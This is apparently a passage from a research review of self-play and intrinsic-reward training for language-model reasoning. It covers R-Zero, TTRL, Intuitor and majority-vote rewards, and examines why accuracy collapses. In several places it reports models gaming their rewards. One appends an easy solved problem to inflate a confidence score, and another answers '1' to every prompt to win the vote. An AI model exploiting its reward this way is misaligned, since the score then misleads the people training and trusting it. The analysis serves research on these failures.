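Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran R-Zero for ten rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. The model's mathematics average started at 46.2, peaked at 49.1 in round three and ended at 34.6. They used a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to check samples of the generated questions. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. The rest had faults such as missing conditions or contradictory assumptions.

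By round five, the agreement filter was favoring the ambiguous questions that Huang and colleagues had expected it to remove, and only 27.6% of the questions that passed were valid. The filter selects questions that split the Solver's answers, which faulty questions tend to do. By round ten, the majority answer was right only 2.1% of the time, even on valid questions.

To test whether invalid questions cause damage, Li and colleagues trained the same base model on two versions of a 1,273-question set. Both versions contained the same 766 valid questions, and the other 507 were invalid in one and repaired in the other. The model averaged 46.5 with the invalid questions and 49.9 with the repaired ones, so invalid questions do harm, though this 3.4-point gap is much smaller than the full ten-round decline.

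Repetition also grew. Between rounds one and five, the five most common question types rose from 17% to 69% of the sampled training questions. R-Zero's penalty compares wording, so it missed questions that posed the same task in different words. It split the most common type into 22 groups, which weakened the penalty on each. *R-Diverse* (2026) also notes that a penalty applied within one batch can't stop the same questions from returning in later rounds.

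Li and colleagues' alternative, R-Quest, teaches the solver to reject invalid questions and uses a frozen copy of the base model to spot repeated tasks. Its score peaked at 51.9 in round ten, but it had already reached 51.6 within the first five rounds, so the later rounds mostly preserved the gain. Removing the validity check made performance collapse late in training, while removing the repetition check caused a milder decline. R-Quest isn't fully self-contained either, because GPT-5.6-Sol labeled the data that first taught the solver to recognize invalid questions.

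The ten-round comparison did not include Absolute Zero. Its executor rules out wrong answers to valid tasks, but it can't check whether a task is worth learning from. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) argues that self-play methods that reward tasks only by solve rate eventually stop improving, because the proposer drifts towards artificially complex problems. Absolute Zero rewards its proposer this way. Its proposed programs did become more complex and more varied during training, which Zhao, Wu and colleagues regard as a good sign. They also found that the proposer often made code look more convoluted than necessary.

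Other self-play projects use information from outside the model. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), the proposer and solver use a search engine, and *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds human-written examples to R-Zero's loop.

### When the model helps with the checking

He and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on 4,000 Countdown problems, in which a model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. After each attempt, they prompted the model to judge whether its own answer was correct and used that judgment as the reward. This kind of reward falls between a confidence score and a program's check. Both models reached much higher accuracy on separate problems with this reward than with an entropy reward.

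The model itself was the judge in this experiment, although He et al. present the result as evidence for external rewards. The team used a short program, which could check every expression perfectly, to measure true accuracy but not to assign rewards. Reward accuracy fell around step 200 as the model began to exploit its own judgments, then recovered and settled above 50%. The 1.7B base model succeeded with only one of two judging prompts, while its instruction-tuned version succeeded with both. The experiment shows that asking a model to check an answer can work better than rewarding its confidence. A test with a program as the judge would give stronger support for program-based checks.

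*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds code execution to TTRL's vote. For each rollout, a second language model turns the reasoning into a short Python program, and an interpreter runs it. If the result matches the rollout's answer, that rollout gets five votes instead of one. This can let a correct answer win even when most rollouts are wrong. In the earlier example, three rollouts answered 7 and two gave the correct answer, 12. If one of the 12s is the only rollout that passes the check, 12 wins by six votes to three.

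With this change, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% on AIME 2024 after training, compared with 15.8% for TTRL. The gain was only 1.6 points on MATH500, where the majority answer is more often right. Running code accounted for about half of the AIME gain, since the score was 18.3% when the second model judged rollouts without it. The interpreter calculates reliably, but a language model still has to translate the reasoning into code, and its verdicts were right only 73.2% of the time in one test. Discarding every rollout that failed the check therefore worked less well than giving extra votes to those that passed.

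The effect was much larger on logic puzzles about two characters who each always lie or always tell the truth. Such a puzzle has only four possible answers, so lucky hits are less likely. TTRL lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, but accuracy rose to 78.5% when a logic solver checked the rollouts.

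## Do the gains continue with more training, or collapse?

Zuo and colleagues wrote that their method, TTRL, "naturally scales" with model size because larger models vote more accurately, which improves the reward. Zhao and colleagues argued that their method, Intuitor, resists exploitation because its reward changes along with the model. Later experiments support the first claim only in part and contradict the second. In long runs on large problem sets, accuracy has usually fallen eventually, though the timing varies widely with the starting model, the problems and the reward.

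### Do larger models gain more?

TTRL's results are mixed. After training on AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B scored 23.3% and Qwen2.5-32B scored 24.0%. The test has 30 questions, so the 0.7-point difference is about a fifth of a question.

Wang and colleagues ran TTRL on three sizes of instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and reported the final score, not the best score during training. Training again used the test questions.

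| Model size | MATH500 before | MATH500 after | MMLU-Pro math before | MMLU-Pro math after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 50.7 | 62.3 | 39.5 | 10.9 |
| 3B | 63.5 | 70.9 | 53.6 | 46.0 |
| 7B | 74.0 | 79.5 | 72.4 | 76.1 |

On MATH500, the larger models finished higher but gained less, since they also started higher. On the 1,351 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, training hurt the two smaller models and helped the largest. This fits Zuo and colleagues' reasoning, because the 7B model already answered most questions correctly and its votes were probably more reliable.

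Larger models can collapse sooner, however. When He and colleagues trained on majority votes, Qwen3-4B-Base became unstable well before the 1.7B version. The 8B version of OctoThinker, a Llama model with extra mathematical training, collapsed about 40 steps before the 3B version. The researchers suggest that larger models fit noisy rewards faster.

### One answer for every problem

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used the same majority-vote reward as TTRL but trained mainly on problems separate from the test. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three problem sets and averaged its accuracy over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, another American competition. On two of these sets, 12,000 MATH problems and 919 older AIME problems, training with the majority-vote reward matched the peak score of reinforcement learning with true answers.

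The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 competition problems and is harder. Accuracy at first rose about as fast as with labeled training. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that labeled training finally reached, and then fell while labeled training kept improving. The training reward jumped just as accuracy dropped. By step 1,200 the model was answering "1" to every prompt, along with incoherent text. The reward is based on a majority vote, so giving the same answer every time earns a perfect reward. Training on MATH for more than two passes also ended in collapse, and so did training the larger Qwen3-14B-Base on DAPO.

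Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test, so a labeled sample of 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, was enough to choose when to stop.
- **Fixing the labels.** They took the majority votes once, from the starting model, and trained on those answers throughout. Training was much more stable and reached a similar score.
- **Using easier problems.** They kept the third of DAPO on which the starting model's votes were most unanimous, which requires no labels. Accuracy held up over three passes and came close to labeled training on all of DAPO.

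The last remedy also worked on the 14B model, but the team acknowledges that longer training could still cause a collapse. The training reward soon settled around 0.9, which left little for the model to learn from.

Zhao and colleagues tested Intuitor with confidence scores from either the current model or a frozen copy of the starting model. With the frozen copy, the model being trained learned after about 100 updates to raise its score by adding an easy, already solved problem to the end of its answer, and accuracy collapsed. Scores from the current model caused no such failure in that experiment.

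These findings are compatible. With a fixed vote, the model can earn the reward for each problem only by giving one particular answer, whereas a frozen confidence score rewards any text that is predictable under the old model, including irrelevant text. Training on fixed votes can still collapse, though. In an extreme test, He and colleagues sampled rollouts once and made 1,024 updates from the same rewards. The model came to match the votes perfectly, and its scores on three competition tests fell to zero.

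Updating the confidence score does not prevent collapse either. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor on MATH problems. Between steps 30 and 80, the model's average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 while its validation accuracy fell from 73.4% to zero.

### The sharpening theorem

He and colleagues explain part of this with a theorem about majority voting on a single problem. Let p be the share of the model's answers that match the majority. Training maximizes the expected reward minus β times the drift from the current model. If an update went all the way to the best solution, the new share would be

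p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a share of 40% rises to 64% after one update, 83% after two, and 93% after three. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is correct, so a wrong majority grows just as fast as a right one.

The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its share rises at every step. It concludes that the share approaches 100% and that the remainder eventually shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per update, or 0.37 when β = 1. This rate holds only for full updates, while real training takes a small step each time. If every update covers a fraction η of the distance to the best solution, the proof gives an eventual factor of

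1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β))

With η = 0.1 and β = 1, the factor is 0.94, and three updates raise the 40% share only to about 47%. The proof also requires η to stay above some positive minimum. The theorem's main statement assumes only that the share keeps rising, but a share that rises by ever smaller amounts could level off below 100%.

The predicted direction held when He and colleagues tested it directly by training on four problems separately, with 1,024 rollouts per vote. The majority answers never changed, and their shares rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% in 50 steps. Votes are less stable with the eight rollouts the team normally used. The answer with the lowest starting share, 6.6%, would be missing from more than half of all groups of eight.

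The theorem alone predicts a plateau. If every problem settled on its initial majority answer, pass@1 would rise to the accuracy of the initial vote and stay there. Actual runs have ended both above and below that level. TTRL beat the starting model's vote over 64 samples, and He and colleagues found that it also beat a vote over 1,024 samples, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B scoring 68.1% after TTRL compared with 50.8% for the larger vote. They give the benchmark as AIME 2024, where Zuo and colleagues reported only 40.2% for the same model, so the absolute scores are hard to interpret. To beat the initial vote, the model must have turned some wrong majorities into right ones. The collapsed model of Shafayat and colleagues instead lost correct majorities, answering "1" to problems where its original majority answer had been different.

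Training on one problem can change a model's answers to others because the model uses the same weights for all of them. When He and colleagues trained on 25 problems one at a time with an entropy reward, the model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two and from right to wrong on one. They then trained on each of six problems where the most confident rollout was usually wrong, and the answers to two problems not used in that training went from wrong to right. Training directly on those same two problems had already been shown to correct them, so they were favorable cases. The experiment shows that training on some problems can correct answers to others, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

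Transfer can also do harm. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer each of 64 multiple-choice questions with a single letter. The model's answers to most of the questions converged on the same letter.

### How soon does accuracy fall?

He and colleagues compared five intrinsic rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, after tuning the settings for each reward separately.

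| Reward | How training went wrong |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Self-certainty | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Probability of the whole answer | Answers became too short |
| Sequence-level entropy | Answers filled with repetition |
| Token-level entropy | Answers filled with repetition |

Extra tokens lower the probability of the whole answer, so the model learns to write less. The entropy rewards failed because they taught the model to write more. He and colleagues averaged them over the length of the answer, so the model could raise its score by adding text that is easy to predict. Agarwal and colleagues had used sums, which penalize length.

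Tuning considerably changed how soon training collapsed. Majority-vote training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts per problem and within 220 with 16, but it remained stable for a full pass through the data with eight or fewer. More rollouts seem to speed up the move towards the majority answer. A penalty for drifting from the starting model delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Combining the most stable settings delayed it until around step 1,000, or roughly four passes.

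He et al. conclude that collapse is inevitable, which goes somewhat beyond their results. Training with self-certainty as the reward stayed stable at every number of rollouts they tried, although it brought little improvement. A 1.5B Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout majority-vote training, while the accuracy of the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to nearly zero by step 200. These runs may have been too short to reach a collapse, but they show that the starting model matters a lot.

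When collapse happens depends on the starting model, and He and colleagues propose using this timing to predict how much a model would gain from labeled training. They trained seven Qwen, Llama and OLMo models on majority votes and recorded when reward accuracy fell below 1%. Models that collapsed later tended to gain more from training with true answers. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven models with labels.

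This evidence is weaker than it seems. In the accelerated runs, three models collapsed after 14 to 22 steps and the other four after 112 to 195, so much of the correlation could come from the difference between these two groups. He and colleagues also say that the test needs no true answers, but it uses reward accuracy, which can't be calculated without them.

### Are small problem sets safe?

In another experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on subsets of DAPO ranging from 32 to 16,384 problems. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. The results for 32 and 512 problems held in all three repeated runs. Training on 32 problems also moved the model only about half as far from its starting point as training on 512.

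Shafayat and colleagues offer a plausible explanation based on TTRL-style training on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. For nearly every question, the model soon settled on a single answer. Once all the rollouts for a question agree, their advantages are zero and that question no longer changes the model. With a large set, the model keeps meeting new problems on which its rollouts disagree, so training continues to push it towards agreement.

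He and colleagues found gains even when nearly all the labels were wrong. They chose 32 problems on which the starting model's majority answer was incorrect but had more than 40% of the votes. After step 100, none of the pseudo-labels were right, yet scores on AIME 2024 and AMC still improved. The model may not have learned any mathematics from the wrong answers, since other Qwen models have improved with random rewards or by learning to format their answers.

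Wang and colleagues' results show that small training sets do not always prevent collapse. On the 30 questions of AIME 2025, TTRL collapsed with two of their five models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Both had started below 1%, so they had little accuracy to lose. RENT, which rewards low token-level entropy, provides a stronger counterexample. It collapsed on 83 AMC problems with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had started at 34.3%. The stability that He and colleagues found with small sets was for majority voting and may not extend to confidence rewards.

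### Methods meant to prevent collapse

Several newer methods change the reward or limit which rollouts the model learns from. Co-Reward, described in He and colleagues' survey, takes a vote on each question and on a rephrased version of it. Wang and colleagues' method makes smaller updates when the vote is close. It also saves the model's answers to a question once they all agree, and trains on them again if the majority later changes. Lu and colleagues divide each rollout's token confidence scores into ten ranked bands. A rollout beats another if its confidence is higher in at least eight bands, and it earns a reward if it beats at least three quarters of the others. Hwang and Hwang keep the majority vote but add a bonus for rare answers.

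| Method | Model sizes | Length of training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Reward, tested by Wang et al. | 1.5B–7B | 40–240 passes | Collapsed in 3 of 30 tests, as did TTRL |
| Wang et al. | 1.5B–7B | 40–240 passes | Collapsed in 2 of 30 tests |
| Lu et al. | 1.5B | 80 steps on test questions | Still above starting scores |
| Hwang and Hwang | 1.5B | 200 steps | Answers stayed varied, but pass@1 fell below plain voting |

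Training can still collapse with Co-Reward and with Wang and colleagues' method. Both failed on AIME 2025 with the same two models that TTRL failed with. Wang and colleagues say that correcting a wrong majority answer generally requires outside information, and they don't claim to do it. Their saved answers helped a Llama model retain what it had learned, raising its final MATH500 score from 56.3% to 58.4%. But unanimous answers can be wrong, and saving them would preserve the mistakes.

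The method of Lu and colleagues reduces the decline considerably. In one comparison, its accuracy peaked at 73.4% and finished at 72.7%, while Intuitor's fell from 69.7% to 62.7%. Comparing several confidence bands seems to matter, because a simpler version that rewarded the two most confident rollouts in each group peaked at 75.9% but ended at 6.1% in a separate test on Qwen3-1.7B. Even with the full method, accuracy on the training problems fell by about four points between the middle and the end of training, compared with 44 points for Intuitor. These short runs on small models can't establish that the decline stops.

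Hwang and Hwang calculate how much weight their bonus needs for a minority answer to score higher than the majority answer. If seven of eight rollouts agree, the vote gives each of the seven an advantage of 1 over the eighth. The bonus is minus the logarithm of an answer's share, so it is larger for the eighth by log 8 − log(8/7) = log 7, or about 1.95. The eighth therefore scores higher only if the bonus's weight exceeds 1/1.95, or about 0.51. If the bonus is added after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the required weight is about three times as large, because the division roughly triples the vote's advantage in such a group.

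Hwang and Hwang tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 128 MATH500 problems, chosen so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. Without the bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems they tracked ended with at least 95% of samples giving the same answer. With a bonus weight of 0.6, at most 2% did. They call this concentration "collapse", but accuracy still improved. Training with plain voting raised pass@1 from 35.4% to 48.1%, while training with the bonus raised it to only 36.5%.

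The bonus did preserve more correct answers among the samples, with a 71.0% chance that at least one of 32 answers was right, compared with 56.1% without it. However, the bonus doesn't distinguish correct rare answers from incorrect ones, so using this variety requires another way to choose. When a separate reward model picked one of 32 answers, accuracy was 56.9% with the bonus and 52.6% without it. The untrained model scored 60.3%.
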